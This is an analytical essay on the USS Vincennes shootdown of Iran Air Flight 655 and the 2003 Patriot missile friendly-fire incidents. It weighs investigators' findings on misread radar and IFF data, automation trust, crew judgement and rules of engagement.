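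Anyone reading the A-6's figures would also have had to overlook its distance, bearing and identity. The small display at an operator's console gave these along with altitude, so it should have shown a friendly aircraft 110 miles away in a different direction. Someone in a hurry who looked only for altitude and speed could have missed this, but it is harder to believe that several people missed it repeatedly.

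The tapes confirm that somebody called up track 4474 at about the time Rogers said he asked about it. It is hard to see why anyone would have wanted data on a friendly aircraft over the Gulf of Oman just then. The only source for the question is Rogers's later account, and it is not in Fogarty's timeline. The published data also include only one altitude for the A-6, so the claim that it was descending depends on Rogers's account too.

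Roberts, who had supervised the thesis, later wrote *The Vincennes Incident* with Dotterway. They presented the mix-up of track numbers more cautiously than the thesis had, as one possible explanation for the confusion over the flight path, and asked how much it could have contributed.

Fogarty's report states that no track crossover occurred on Link 11, but this finding does not rule out Rogers's explanation. Fogarty reasoned that the number 4131 never belonged to two aircraft at once. That is correct, but the number reassigned to another aircraft was 4474, and his own timeline records each step of the change.

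The track number was therefore reused, and this may well have produced one wrong report when the airliner was between 20 and 25 miles away. Rogers held his fire at 20 miles, so that report alone did not lead him to shoot. The later reports of descent came mainly from the tactical information coordinator. He remembered the number changing when the aircraft was still more than 30 miles away, so he was one of the people least likely to look up the wrong track. Fogarty's suggestion of a mix-up between range and altitude better explains the coordinator's reports.

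### How experienced crews handle conflicting data

After the attack on the Stark and the Vincennes shootdown, the Navy set up a research programme, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), which designed and tested new displays for combat information centers. *Air Threat Assessment*, by Liebhaber and Feher, describes later studies that grew out of the programme. The participants were Navy personnel who had worked in air defence at sea, in Aegis combat information centers, for an average of three and a half years.

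The researchers identified 18 cues that these people used to judge how threatening an aircraft was. The six most important were, in order, where the aircraft came from, its IFF mode, intelligence reports, its altitude, how close it was to an airway, and any radar signals it was sending.

Participants first guessed what kind of aircraft they were looking at, and this guess determined which cues they checked and what values they expected. When the data conflicted with the guess, they kept it but raised or lowered their threat rating, and in about 36 per cent of cases they also explained how the conflicting data could still fit.

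The two strongest cues, the airfield and the Mode II code, reached the Vincennes crew first. They had already decided the aircraft was a fighter by the time its altitude became informative. Fogarty called this scenario fulfilment and linked it to stress. The later studies suggest that trained people hold on to a first guess even when they are not under fire.

The studies cannot show what happened aboard the Vincennes, and the participants may have learned from that case. But more than a decade after the shootdown, air-defence officers who reviewed a new display still wanted help with the problem Rogers had described. They asked for the display to list a track's earlier numbers, which Liebhaber and Feher thought useful where one aircraft had received several.

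### Automation bias, algorithm aversion or neither

Fogarty wrote that Rogers "might not have engaged" if the computer had been his only source of tactical information. On that view, the crew's mistake was to trust the machine too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), a paper about an experiment with West Point cadets, takes the same position. It repeats the claim that Aegis identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, adds that the crew rejected this output under extreme stress, and uses the case to argue that algorithm aversion can do as much harm as automation bias.

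Crowe's endorsement in the US Department of Defense report is hard to reconcile with their description. He wrote that Aegis "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". The ship's settings support this. The declassified report describes one automatic rule for identifying aircraft that morning. The rule labelled unidentified contacts as assumed enemies if they were above 55,000 feet and flying at 1,150 knots or more, so it did not apply to an Airbus at 12,000 feet.

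The crew had assigned the labels on the large screens, so someone who trusted those screens completely would have concluded that a fighter was approaching. The evidence for an airliner was on the smaller displays, whose figures showed a steady climb, a Mode III code and no Mode II code. Kahn and colleagues are right that the system held data that should have made the crew doubt the F-14 identification, but the crew were not rejecting an identification made by the system.

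The crew relied on the remote control indicator for the Mode II code but neglected the altitude on the main Aegis displays. Their trust in each has to be judged separately, which makes the dispute over whether they trusted the equipment easier to settle.

The Mode II report has some features of automation bias. People acted on a device's misleading output even though better evidence was available, since Aegis had been querying the same aircraft every minute without getting a Mode II reply. But the device had not classified the aircraft as hostile or recommended anything. It displayed a code that some aircraft really had sent, and a person attributed it to the airliner. The tactical information coordinator did check, with his second query, but failed to change his mind.

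The altitude reading is the better candidate for algorithm aversion, because Aegis was right and the crew acted on a contrary report. But aversion means rejecting an output, and most of the people concerned never consulted it. Lieutenant Commander Lustig had the correct altitude in front of him but took his colleagues' word instead. Rogers usually left the small display to men he thought could read it better. Neither is known to have seen the true altitude in the last half minute and disbelieved it.

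The identification is therefore a weak example of automation bias, and the altitude error is a weaker example of algorithm aversion. The case is a poor general warning against trusting automation too much or too little. Trusting the main displays more would have helped, but so would trusting the IFF box less. Simply telling the crew to "trust the equipment" would not have helped them choose between the box, which had shown Mode II, and the computer, which had not. Rogers also could not have concluded from the computer's figures alone that the aircraft was harmless.

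### How well the cues separated an airliner from a fighter

The argument that the equipment's readings were ambiguous depends on how well each one distinguished an airliner from an attacker. The table shows this for the main readings, using facts the investigators collected.

| Cue | If the contact was an airliner | If it was an attacking fighter | How well the cue separated them |
|---|---|---|---|
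| No reply to warnings | Likely if the pilot was busy or not listening | Likely | Poorly |
| Take-off 27 minutes after the scheduled time | Delays happen | A fighter has no public timetable | Poorly |
| Three to four miles off the airway's centre line | Normal, because the airway was 20 miles wide | Possible, because an attacker might use the airway as cover | Hardly at all |
| No radar emissions | Possible, because the ship could miss a weather radar | Possible, because an F-14 can fly with its radar off | Slightly, in favour of an airliner |
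| Speed of about 380 knots | Close to an Airbus's usual climbing speed of 350 to 370 knots | Within an F-14's patrol speed of 350 to 400 knots | Hardly at all |
| Mode II reply | Not expected, because Airbus never delivered an aircraft with Mode II | Possible, though Iranian fighters sometimes sent no code | Well, if the reply had come from this aircraft |
| Steady climb through 12,000 feet | Expected after take-off | Possible, but less likely so close to the target | Fairly well, in favour of an airliner |

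The aircraft's failure to answer was weaker evidence of hostile intent than it seemed. The ships sent five warnings on the military distress frequency and four on the international one. A pilot who was not listening would miss all nine for the same reason, although nine unanswered warnings seem much more sinister than one. A reply would not have shown that the aircraft was civilian either, since the Iranian military patrol plane to the west had answered its challenge that morning.

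Flight 655's late departure removed one reason to expect an airliner, but it was not evidence of a fighter. Ten civilian flights were due to leave Bandar Abbas that Sunday. Flight 655 was scheduled for 0950 local time and the next flight for 1240, so an aircraft taking off at 1017 matched no scheduled departure. A crew that allowed for delays would have had Flight 655 as the one obvious candidate.

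Rogers gave weight to the aircraft's position because the airliners he had seen kept to the middle of the airway. The screen in front of Lustig contributed to this emphasis because it showed the airway as a single line and did not indicate that it was 20 miles wide. Crowe thought the position was a minor point either way, because airways covered more than half the Gulf and military aircraft sometimes followed them.

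Two captains drew different conclusions from the lack of radar signals. The captain of the Sides took it as one reason to judge the aircraft no threat. Rogers had waited when the aircraft was 20 miles away for a signal confirming it was a fighter, but he decided that an F-14 might be keeping its radar off. Both inferences were reasonable, which suggests that the cue was weak. Iran's Maverick missiles did not need radar guidance, because the launching pilot only had to keep the target in sight.

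Altitude was more useful, but the crew had to look at the trend. A single reading of 9,000 or 10,000 feet fit either kind of aircraft, as Crowe pointed out. A pilot about to bomb the ship or crash into it would probably not keep climbing to 13,000 feet within ten miles of it, though the climb did not rule out a missile attack.

Weak cues can add up to strong evidence. If five independent cues were each twice as likely to come from an attacker as from a harmless aircraft, together they would multiply the odds of an attack by 32. The cues in the Gulf were weaker and less independent than that. Fogarty listed 16 factors behind the decision to fire, and seven of them did not describe anything the aircraft had done. Those seven included the attack on the Stark, the holiday warning and the position of the patrol plane. They were sound reasons to expect trouble that day, but they would have applied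 equally to any aircraft flying out of Bandar Abbas.

Without the false readings, the evidence favoured an airliner but was not conclusive. That ambiguity can explain why a careful crew might have failed to rule out an attack, but not why the Vincennes crew told their commander that an F-14 was closing on them. The only cue that strongly suggested a fighter was the Mode II code, which had not come from the aircraft they were tracking.

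### Did the designers make the error?

Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies how experienced people make decisions under pressure, devotes a chapter of *Sources of Power* (1998) to the shootdown. The chapter is part of his discussion of mental simulation, in which people test an explanation by imagining the events it would require. If the explanation needs too many special assumptions, it starts to look wrong.

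For the aircraft to be an airliner, it had to have left late, its pilot had to have heard none of the warnings, and it had to be flying into the middle of a gun battle. That explanation also could not account for the Mode II code. An F-14 would have had to keep its radar off and climb as it approached, but the climb was no longer a difficulty once the crew believed the aircraft was descending. Given what they had been told, the crew were not irrational to prefer the fighter explanation. The fault was in the information, so the equipment that supplied it needs examining.

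Fogarty and Crowe both wrote that Aegis had worked as designed, but a system that works as designed can still mislead its users. The range gate stayed behind when the selected aircraft moved, and the track number changed without an alert. To tell whether an aircraft was climbing, an operator had to read its altitude on a small display, remember it and compare it with a later reading. He had to do this while watching other contacts and listening to a crowded voice circuit.

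The officers conceded much of the charge in their recommendations. Fogarty asked the Navy to find a way to make the gate follow the selected track, and to consider showing altitude on the large screens. After Crowe and the defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, visited a mock-up of the system and watched a partial reconstruction of the shootdown, Crowe thought a captain needed some way to separate crucial information from the rest. He recommended further work on the displays, including a label on the large screens to show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending.

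Fogarty also thought the Navy's tools for telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones were designed mainly for the open ocean, where long-range radar gives a crew time to study a contact. Flight 655 took off only 47 miles from the ship, and Crowe blamed geography for the lost time. But the Navy, not the equipment's designers or operators, had decided to send the ship into those waters.

The case against the designers is strongest for the Mode II report. The supervisor could have moved the gate by hand, but little about the box would have led him to suspect that he needed to. Fogarty asked for a review of IFF training, which suggests he doubted that operators understood the box's settings well enough. The case is weaker for the altitude because the display, though awkward, was correct, and the officer who called out "possible COMAIR" used the same equipment to see that the aircraft was climbing.

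Dotterway describes the wider fault as a lack of negative feedback: nothing in the system or the crew's routine worked to correct an error once it had spread. A label reading "ascending" on the large screen could have done so, because Rogers would have seen it as he listened to reports of a descent. A rule requiring Lustig to check any report that changed the picture just before firing, which Crowe also recommended, could have done the same. The label would have required new software, but Lustig could have made the check with the display he already had.

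## USS Vincennes: an aggressive captain or permissive rules of engagement

The Vincennes had been chasing gunboats towards the Iranian coast when its missiles hit Flight 655. Captain Rogers's critics argue that he had no need to be there and that he created the pressure under which his crew failed. Another explanation is that the rules of engagement were too permissive, because they let a captain fire on an aircraft that had not attacked anyone. Both explanations can be partly true, since permissive rules matter more when a captain is aggressive.

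### A reputation from the first patrol

The main witness against Rogers is David Carlson, who commanded the frigate Sides on the day of the shootdown. He gave his account to David Evans, who published a case study in 1993 in *Proceedings*, the U.S. Naval Institute's magazine. Carlson saw the shootdown as the climax of aggressive behavior that Rogers had first shown a month earlier.

On 2 June, the second day of the Vincennes's first patrol in the Gulf, an Iranian frigate stopped a bulk carrier and sent a party aboard to look for war supplies bound for Iraq. International law allowed such a search. The Vincennes took tactical control of the Sides, and Rogers ordered it to fall in about 1,500 yards behind the Iranian ship. Carlson had just joined the Sides to take over from its captain, Robert Hattan. Hattan protested by radio that the move would inflame the situation. American forces had sunk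 or badly damaged several Iranian warships in April, and Hattan feared the Iranian captain would think he was being trapped. Headquarters in Bahrain agreed with Hattan, released the Sides from Rogers's control and told the Vincennes to back off and observe.

In his memoir, Rogers described himself as cautious in this incident and dated it to 14 June, during his second patrol. He told Evans that the date was an error. Carlson thought the error made Rogers look better, because the true date made him seem like "a loose cannon on his first patrol".

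The crew of the Sides started calling the Vincennes "Robocruiser". Evans also quotes a letter to Carlson from an analyst who had helped run Navy war games and remembered Rogers breaking the rules of engagement in them. But the analyst wrote it in September 1989, when he knew about the shootdown and that Carlson was a critic of Rogers. The events of 2 June are better evidence, because Hattan confirmed them and headquarters acted on his protest at the time. They show that Rogers misjudged one confrontation, though he obeyed the order to withdraw.

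### Who was closing on whom?

According to the US Department of Defense report, Rogers first went north on 3 July because the destroyer squadron commander sent him at 0412 GMT to investigate gunboats that seemed to be preparing to attack a merchant ship. No merchant ship asked for help. At 0615 the Vincennes's helicopter reported that some of the boats had fired at it, and Rogers headed towards them at high speed.

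The Vincennes helicopter's pilot admitted to investigators that he had flown within two to three miles of the boats, although his orders were to stay at least four miles away. He later denied this in a letter to Newsweek. The shots that Rogers cited as a hostile act therefore probably came after the pilot had flown closer than his orders allowed, though there is no evidence that Rogers told him to do so.

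Rogers told Evans that he went north to bring the helicopter back under the protection of his air defences. He told another interviewer that he lost contact with it beyond 15 miles. Evans answered that the helicopter could fly away at 90 knots, three times the ship's speed, and that the ship's missiles already covered the area where it was flying.

The times suggest that Rogers asked for permission to fire before the boats turned towards the American ships. Rear Admiral Fogarty's summary implies that he asked afterwards, having taken the turn of two boats as hostile intent. Rogers made his request at 0639. Rear Admiral Less, the task force commander, asked him to verify that the boats were not leaving, and the Vincennes answered that they were closing. Rogers received permission at 0641. In July 1992 Admiral Crowe, by then retired, told the House Armed Services Committee that the boats had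 turned towards the Vincennes at 0642. The Vincennes opened fire at 0643.

If Crowe had the time right, Less gave permission based on a misleading report. Rogers may not have lied, since a ship moving at 30 knots will gain on any slower boat, whichever way the boat is pointing, and someone watching the distance shrink could have called the boats "closing". But Less asked the right question, because the rules required a captain to end a pursuit once the hostile force no longer posed an immediate threat. Rogers told Fogarty that he had been prepared to break off until the boats began to close, but by Crowe's timing he asked to fire three minutes before they turned.

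Evans thought the boats had been running for home. He watched a videotape that Navy journalists had made on the Vincennes's bridge. It showed one boat apparently drifting between the two American ships and the crew of another relaxing on deck. The first Iranian shots on the tape landed hundreds of yards short, 45 seconds after the Vincennes began firing.

Some evidence supports Rogers. The captain of the frigate Elmer Montgomery, accompanying the Vincennes, said that two boats had manoeuvred erratically and appeared to close in, and he reported small-arms fire from them. The boats' rockets and machine guns could seriously harm a ship's crew at close range. Evans argued that the boats' crews might not have known the cruiser was coming, because visibility was four miles at best, but Fogarty recorded an estimate of eight to ten miles that morning.

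Rogers's request for permission can be read in two ways. Carlson pointed out that a captain under real threat did not need to ask, so the delay suggested to him that the boats were not dangerous. Rogers replied that he had been trained to ask his superior. Asking would be unexpected from a reckless captain, but it also fits a captain who wanted to attack and was unsure that self-defence would cover him.

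### The crossing into Iranian waters

In 1988 American officials said that the Vincennes had been in international waters when it fired on the airliner. On 1 July 1992 ABC's *Nightline* and Newsweek jointly reported that the ship had been in Iranian waters. *Inquiry Into U.S. Account of Iran Jet Downing Sought*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported that the Pentagon conceded that week that the ship had been there for at least part of the incident.

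Rogers had told Evans a few days earlier that his ship had never entered Iran's waters, and after the broadcast he insisted on CNN that it had been in international waters. The evidence against him is strong. Crowe confirmed the crossing from the Aegis tapes, and the International Civil Aviation Organization's 1988 report used data from American officers to place the ship well inside the 12-mile limit. The videotape recorded the navigator announcing that the ship was crossing the line on its way out. The fuller text of the US Department of Defense report, which the Pentagon declassified later, states that the Vincennes entered Iranian waters "during the engagement". Evans put the crossing at about 0640, before the shooting started.

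The rules let American ships enter Iranian waters only in pursuit of a force that had attacked them and still posed an imminent threat. The shots at the helicopter might count as an attack, but it is doubtful that the boats still posed an imminent threat if they had not yet turned. Crowe told the House committee that the ship had a right of innocent passage. Evans objected that this right covers ships on their way somewhere, whereas the Vincennes was chasing boats.

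The 1992 reports combined this disclosure with a larger accusation. According to Roberts, the Newsweek article described a cover-up of "a naval fiasco, of an overeager captain" and a panicked crew. The journalists also suggested that the United States had been provoking Iran in order to help Iraq, and Senator Sam Nunn asked the Pentagon to investigate. Rogers said he knew of no orders to provoke Iran. TIME's *Sailing The Sea of Lies* reported that Crowe had already discredited a major claim in the secret-war theory, that American forces had seized several Iranian vessels besides the minelayer Iran Ajr. The evidence that the ship entered Iranian waters does not depend on that theory.

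Crossing the line did not make the airliner harder to identify, because the crew would have seen the same aircraft coming from the same airfield a mile further south. But it does suggest that Rogers pressed the pursuit further than his orders clearly allowed. Less shares some responsibility for that, since he could have refused permission to fire. However, the data link on his flagship was not working, and he relied on the Vincennes for reports of what the boats were doing and, twelve minutes later, for the identity of the aircraft.

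### What the Sides comparison tests

The Sides tracked the same aircraft on its own radar, and its captain, Carlson, had received the same rules of engagement and general intelligence as the captain of the Vincennes. Cox writes that Carlson judged the aircraft to be an airliner, but Carlson told Evans that he took it for an F-14 and judged that it was not a threat.

Carlson first saw the contact at about 3,000 feet and 350 knots. When he asked, he was told that it was sending no radar signals and that no one had reached it by radio. He then had his missile-guidance radar illuminate it, a standard warning to Iranian military aircraft. The aircraft kept flying towards the Vincennes. Carlson told his officers that it was no threat because it was climbing and slow, had no radar on and was well within range of his missiles. He also knew of no case in which an F-14 had attacked a ship.

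When he heard the Vincennes announce that it would fire at 20 miles, he went through the reasons again. Then he began to doubt himself. The Vincennes had Aegis and an intelligence team, and he thought Rogers might know something he did not.

Both captains mistook the aircraft for an F-14, so Carlson's restraint did not come from recognising an airliner. His judgement shows that the rules did not oblige a captain to treat every Iranian fighter as an attacker. Intelligence gave that judgement some support, since the task force's message of 26 June had described the F-14s at Bandar Abbas as an increased threat to allied *aircraft*. But Rogers also had reason to worry about ships, because his briefing on arrival had covered the possibility that Iran would fit F-14s with bombs.

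The two captains' circumstances were otherwise very different.

| | Vincennes | Sides |
|---|---|---|
| Gunfight | Under way | None |
| Aircraft's course | Straight towards the ship | Passing at a distance |
| Altitude reports near the end | Descending | Climbing |
| IFF information | A false report of a military code | A civilian code, which did not reach the captain |
| Result of wrongly judging it harmless | A possible hit on his own ship | A possible hit on another ship |

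Carlson might have decided differently if an aircraft had been coming straight at him and a petty officer had been shouting that it was descending. He acknowledged that Rogers may have been hearing such reports. Carlson's restraint is weak evidence that Rogers was unusually aggressive in the last minute, because the two men were told different things and also differed in temperament.

A correct identification also failed to reach the captain of the Sides, even though his ship was not in the gunfight and he was sceptical of the threat. In the US Department of Defense timeline, a sailor on the Sides evaluated the aircraft as an Iranian flight carrying pilgrims at about 0651, about three minutes before Rogers turned the key. Another sailor recalled that the tactical action officer had been told, but that officer did not remember it. Carlson learned of the civilian code only after the missiles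 had hit. He told Evans that he took some responsibility, because he could have pushed for a second look and might then have warned Rogers.

The aircraft's lack of reaction to Carlson's radar warning could have been a clue. By his account, Iranian military aircraft turned for home when an American ship illuminated them. Airliners do not normally carry equipment that detects such a radar, and the Navy expected no reaction from them. A contact that flew on was therefore either an airliner or a military aircraft whose pilot was determined to attack. Neither captain seems to have treated the lack of a reaction as evidence that the contact was an airliner.

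### What the rules allowed

The rules in force on 3 July made the defence of the ship a captain's primary responsibility. He could declare a force hostile by himself if there was no time to consult his superiors. He normally had to identify an aircraft positively before firing on it, but not if it committed a hostile act or showed hostile intent. An unidentified aircraft that seems to be attacking also seems to show hostile intent, so this exception covered the case in which a mistake was most likely.

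A supporting order listed the warnings a ship should try if its radio calls went unanswered, including locking on with radar and firing flares and warning shots. If the contact kept approaching and the captain thought an attack was imminent, he had a right and a duty to act. The order also stated, "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack."

The 1987 attack on the Stark led the Navy to stress this authority, which already existed. The Navy's 1973 regulations recognised a right to fire first against an immediate threat, according to a May 1989 article on rules of engagement in *Proceedings*, also published by the U.S. Naval Institute. The article also argues that, unless an opponent shoots first, no rule can specify in advance exactly when his behaviour justifies force, so someone on the scene has to judge his intentions.

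Another passage in the supporting order, dating from September 1986, eight months before the Stark was hit, described suicide attack as the most serious threat and warned that the attacker would probably behave normally until the last moment. This made it hard for a crew to establish that an airliner was harmless, since a disguised attacker would also show a civilian code and fly on an airway. Fogarty reasoned similarly in his opinions, writing that commanders could not disregard an aircraft with a civilian code on a commercial airway if it was heading for their ship.

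A separate task force directive applied the label "unknown assumed enemy" to every track originating in Iran, so every airliner leaving Bandar Abbas would have started with it. A crew then needed a reason to clear an aircraft, whereas a neutral label would have required a reason to suspect it. Fogarty recommended no change to the rules of engagement, but General Crist ordered a correction to the directive's guidance on "all" tracks and questioned its criteria for recognising a commercial aircraft.

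President Reagan had widened the Navy's task in April 1988. *U.S. Authorizes Defense of Neutral Ships in Gulf*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported that an American captain could now answer a distress call from a neutral tanker under attack near his ship. Before that, according to Cox, American ships could manoeuvre to deter such attacks but could fire only to defend themselves. The change gave warships more reason to approach Iranian gunboats, but Rogers and Less both justified firing on 3 July by citing the shots at the helicopter and the boats' approach, which the older rules on self-defence would also have covered.

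### Did the rules make a difference?

Scott Sagan, an American political scientist, regards the rules of engagement as a permissive cause of the shootdown, meaning that they allowed it to happen but were not enough to bring it about. The false reports gave Rogers a reason to fire, but tighter rules might still have required him to wait.

*Naval Rules of Engagement* (Hayes, 1989) gives reason to doubt that the wording of the rules mattered so much. Drawing on his service as a naval officer and on how the Navy had applied its rules in the Gulf, Hayes concluded that rules provide the framework for using force, but that a commander's perceptions do much to determine when he acts on those rules. If that was true of the Vincennes, Rogers's belief that an F-14 was attacking mattered more than the text that permitted him to respond.

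Other encounters fit both views. American ships shot down none of the 125 Iranian military aircraft they challenged in the month before Flight 655. On 2 July, the crew of the cruiser Halsey warned off an Iranian F-14 they considered potentially threatening. Captains were evidently not firing at every Iranian aircraft they were allowed to suspect. But if most of those aircraft turned away, as Carlson's experience suggests, the encounters don't show what a captain would do about one that kept coming. When an Iranian F-4 ignored repeated warnings and kept approaching the cruiser Wainwright on 18 April, the ship fired and damaged it.

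Flight 655 looked much like that F-4 to the Vincennes crew. An airliner whose pilot had not heard the warnings could not do what the Iranian fighters did to avoid being shot at. This supports Sagan's view, because the rules gave a captain no separate test for an innocent aircraft that did not answer.

Distance also affects how cautious a captain can be. The 1989 *Proceedings* article describes a fight off Libya that January, in which two American F-14s turned away from approaching Libyan fighters five times before firing. The lead pilot was more cautious than his rules required, which the article attributes partly to the room he had. Rogers was much closer to the airfield that the threat appeared to come from.

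### If the captain or the rules had been different

In his endorsement of the US Department of Defense report, Crowe wrote that Rogers had no other prudent course, "given what was in his mind at the time". He also defended Rogers publicly in August 1988, and the Los Angeles Times quoted his view that Rogers "did what his nation expected of him". Crowe was judging a captain who was already in a gunfight and believed an F-14 was approaching. Evans was mainly criticising the decisions that had brought the ship into that situation, so both could be right.

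Suppose a more cautious captain had commanded the Vincennes from early that morning, under the same rules. Once he knew the helicopter was safe, he could have stopped well short of Iranian waters and watched the boats. Without a gunfight, his attention would have been free, and he would have had no reason to connect the aircraft with one. He would probably also have had more time. The aircraft was closing at five to six miles a minute, so every ten miles farther from Bandar Abbas would have given him another 100 to 120 seconds.

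The Vincennes's earlier patrols offer a rough test of both explanations. The ship patrolled the western approaches to the Strait of Hormuz from 1 to 8 June and from 12 to 16 June. Flight 655 was scheduled for Tuesdays and Sundays, so it was due to fly four times during those patrols if the timetable that the Navy circulated in late June already applied. Rogers was in command, under the rules issued after the Stark attack, and he did not shoot it down. The comparison is imperfect because the ship could have been elsewhere in its patrol area and Iran moved its F-14s to Bandar Abbas only on 25 June. Still, it suggests that neither Rogers's temperament nor the rules were enough without the special circumstances of 3 July, one of which Rogers had helped to create by pursuing the boats.

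If the cautious captain had taken over only for the last minute, he would have heard that an F-14 with a military code was descending towards him, had ignored every warning and was close enough to launch a missile. He would also have known that his own missiles became less effective inside ten miles. With that information, many careful officers would have fired. In Bahrain, where nobody was shooting at him, Less had agreed to the plan, although he could not check what the Vincennes told him.

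Rogers had already let the aircraft pass the 20-mile mark. Doubting his crew's reports would have been more useful than waiting longer, and might have saved the aircraft. The officer who called "possible COMAIR" had given him a reason to doubt them. If Rogers had then asked for the altitude to be read again from the display, he would probably have learned that the aircraft was climbing. He can fairly be criticised for failing to check, but that is different from being eager to fight.

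Whether stricter rules would have stopped Rogers depends on the rule. Restoring the rules from before the Stark attack would have changed little, since they also allowed him to fire at an aircraft that showed hostile intent. Requiring positive identification in every case might not have worked either, because the crew thought they had it. Crist wrote that the Mode II report and the F-14 entry formed "a positive, authoritative identification", though it was wrong.

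A rule requiring visual identification before firing would have saved Flight 655, but it would sometimes have forced a ship without fighter cover to let a real attacker shoot first, as the Stark had done. No American fighters were overhead to identify the aircraft, and by that morning's estimate lookouts could see eight to ten miles at most, which was less than the range of a Maverick missile.

Tighter control of the pursuit would have had fewer drawbacks. The existing rules already told ships to keep their distance from Iranian craft, to break off when a threat had passed and to stay out of Iranian waters except in narrow circumstances. Rear Admiral Less did ask whether the boats were leaving, but the only answer came from the Vincennes, and he needed a way to check it.

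## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003: a British Tornado and a US Navy Hornet

The Patriot crew who shot down a British Tornado on 22 March 2003 relied mainly on a symbol on their own computer's screen to judge what was approaching. They could not compare it with what other units saw because the equipment they needed was still on its way from the United States. On 2 April, soldiers at two other batteries and a command centre compared what they saw, and their agreement made them more confident in a mistaken judgement before a Patriot missile shot down a US Navy Hornet and killed its pilot.

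### The Tornado

The aircraft, ZG710, was the second of a pair flying back to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. At 2348 GMT (0248 on 23 March in Kuwait) it was at 17,938 feet and had just begun to descend. According to the Ministry of Defence, the Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared indicating an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them. When their IFF query got no reply, they fired in self-defence.

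The battery could reach its battalion headquarters only by radio, through a neighbouring battery that had full voice and data links. The Royal Air Force board of inquiry thought that a wider picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft whose transponder was not working. The lack of full links may also explain why nobody had loaded the Mode I codes.

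Those codes might not have saved this aircraft. The board thought a failed power supply was the most likely reason the Tornado did not respond. If that supply fed the whole transponder, Mode I would have failed along with Mode IV.

Nobody had noticed the fault. The ground crew had tested Mode IV before the engines started, and a British missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft logged no problem. The navigator checked the switches at the right times. Yet the board found no firm evidence that ZG710 had answered any query during the mission. Some power failures did not set off the cockpit warning, and the airmen could have followed the procedure for returning without IFF only if they had known that theirs had failed.

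Riggs (2004), a Texas television reporter who had travelled with a Patriot battalion, recalls in the investigation *Blue On Blue* that early rumours reaching another battery blamed the dead Tornado crew. The board found that the crew had not switched off the IFF and had flown at the speeds and heights published for returning to base. Those procedures did not allow for the positions of the Patriot batteries.

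The US Army had trained its Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats rather than Iraq's weapons, and did not focus on spotting false alarms. The board thought that if this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

### Two findings on the same day

The British and American conclusions both came out on 14 May 2004. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that US Central Command, which ran the war, had found no negligence. The Patriot crew had followed existing procedures and the rules of engagement, and nobody faced charges or discipline. Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder.

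Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister, told Parliament in a written statement that the immediate cause was that the Patriot battery misidentified the Tornado while following its self-defence rules. He listed those rules, the wide criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles and the Tornado's transponder as contributory factors. Of the board's eight contributory factors, five concerned Patriot and its crew, one the transponder, and two the air routes and the instructions to aircrew.

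Neither government blamed the soldiers, but the British account explains more. The transponder's failure was necessary for the shootdown, but the Army already knew that many friendly aircraft would fail to identify themselves. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* quotes an Army lessons-learned briefing that past exercises and tests in the region had shown "too many points of failure". Some transponders had jammed because too many units were querying them at once. If commanders expect some friendly aircraft to fail to identify themselves, they need criteria and rules that prevent those aircraft from being shot down.

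### Looking above the crew

*A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013), a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, examines the Tornado shootdown using CAST (Causal Analysis based on STAMP). STAMP is an accident model by the engineer Nancy Leveson, who supervised the thesis. It treats safety as a problem of control rather than of broken parts. The analyst first identifies the hazards and the constraints that should have contained them, then maps who controls whom. At each level, the analyst asks which controls were missing and which beliefs made people's decisions seem sensible to them.

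McCarthy named three hazards: a friendly aircraft was within a battery's range, nobody identified it as friendly, and the battery fired at it. Commanders could not remove the first without giving up the mission, since the aircraft and the missiles had to share the theatre, so they could only make the other two less likely.

McCarthy then worked upwards from the battery and the aircrew to the combined headquarters in Qatar. Battalion headquarters had deliberately let the battery operate alone, with Mode IV as its only means of identifying friends, to protect nearby troops while the communications equipment was in transit. He argues that the battalion could still have used the radio relay to send narrower criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which the crew could have typed in by hand. The relay was too slow for the crew to ask about a track when they had a minute to decide, but fast enough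 to change the settings beforehand.

Higher in the chain of command, the air command's approach procedures had aircraft descend within range of the battery, and the land command did not warn its batteries about friendly aircraft nearby. The two commands had exchanged liaison officers, but this evidently had little effect. Above them, the combined headquarters had no policy limiting the criteria for classifying a target as a missile to weapons Iraq was likely to have.

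The thesis relies on the published British and American summaries, so it reorganises the evidence rather than adding to it. Some of the beliefs it attributes to people are guesses, including its suggestion that the battalion may have expected IFF to be enough. The method involves looking for a fault at every level, so it tends to find one, and it does not rank the faults.

One way to rank them is to ask which changes would have helped after the transponder failed. A data link might have shown the crew a friendly aircraft, and narrower criteria might have kept the missile symbol off their screen. An IFF check after take-off, which the head of the air force's Strike Command recommended, could have exposed the fault hours earlier. More ground tests would have helped only if the fault existed before take-off.

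Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, traces the problem further back, to how the military buys software. He argues that procurement officials and contractors give operators too little say until the design is hard to change, and so "set end-users up to fail", both on the Vincennes and in the Patriot batteries. Patriot's criteria, written to cover missiles from all over the world, fit that argument. But if McCarthy is right that a crew could have narrowed them by hand, commanders in Kuwait share the responsibility with the designers. Those commanders may not have known how much the settings mattered. An Army information paper, *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (Douglas, 2003), described general knowledge of Patriot's start-up data and their effect on the air battle as "minimal".

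### An American pilot fires on a Patriot radar

On 24 March, the day after the Tornado was shot down by Kuwaiti time, a US Air Force F-16 did hit a Patriot battery with an anti-radiation missile. Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery* reported that the battery's radar had locked on to the jet about 30 miles south of Najaf. The missile damaged the radar but hurt nobody.

According to Government Executive, the battery's crew had taken cover and left the system to operate automatically, and it misidentified the F-16 as hostile. UPI (2003), citing the Washington Post, reported that the soldiers were sheltering from artillery. Philip Coyle, a former head of Pentagon weapons testing, thought the F-16's pilot might have mistaken the radar for an Iraqi one. He told the Los Angeles Times, in *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*, that the pilot "did the right thing".

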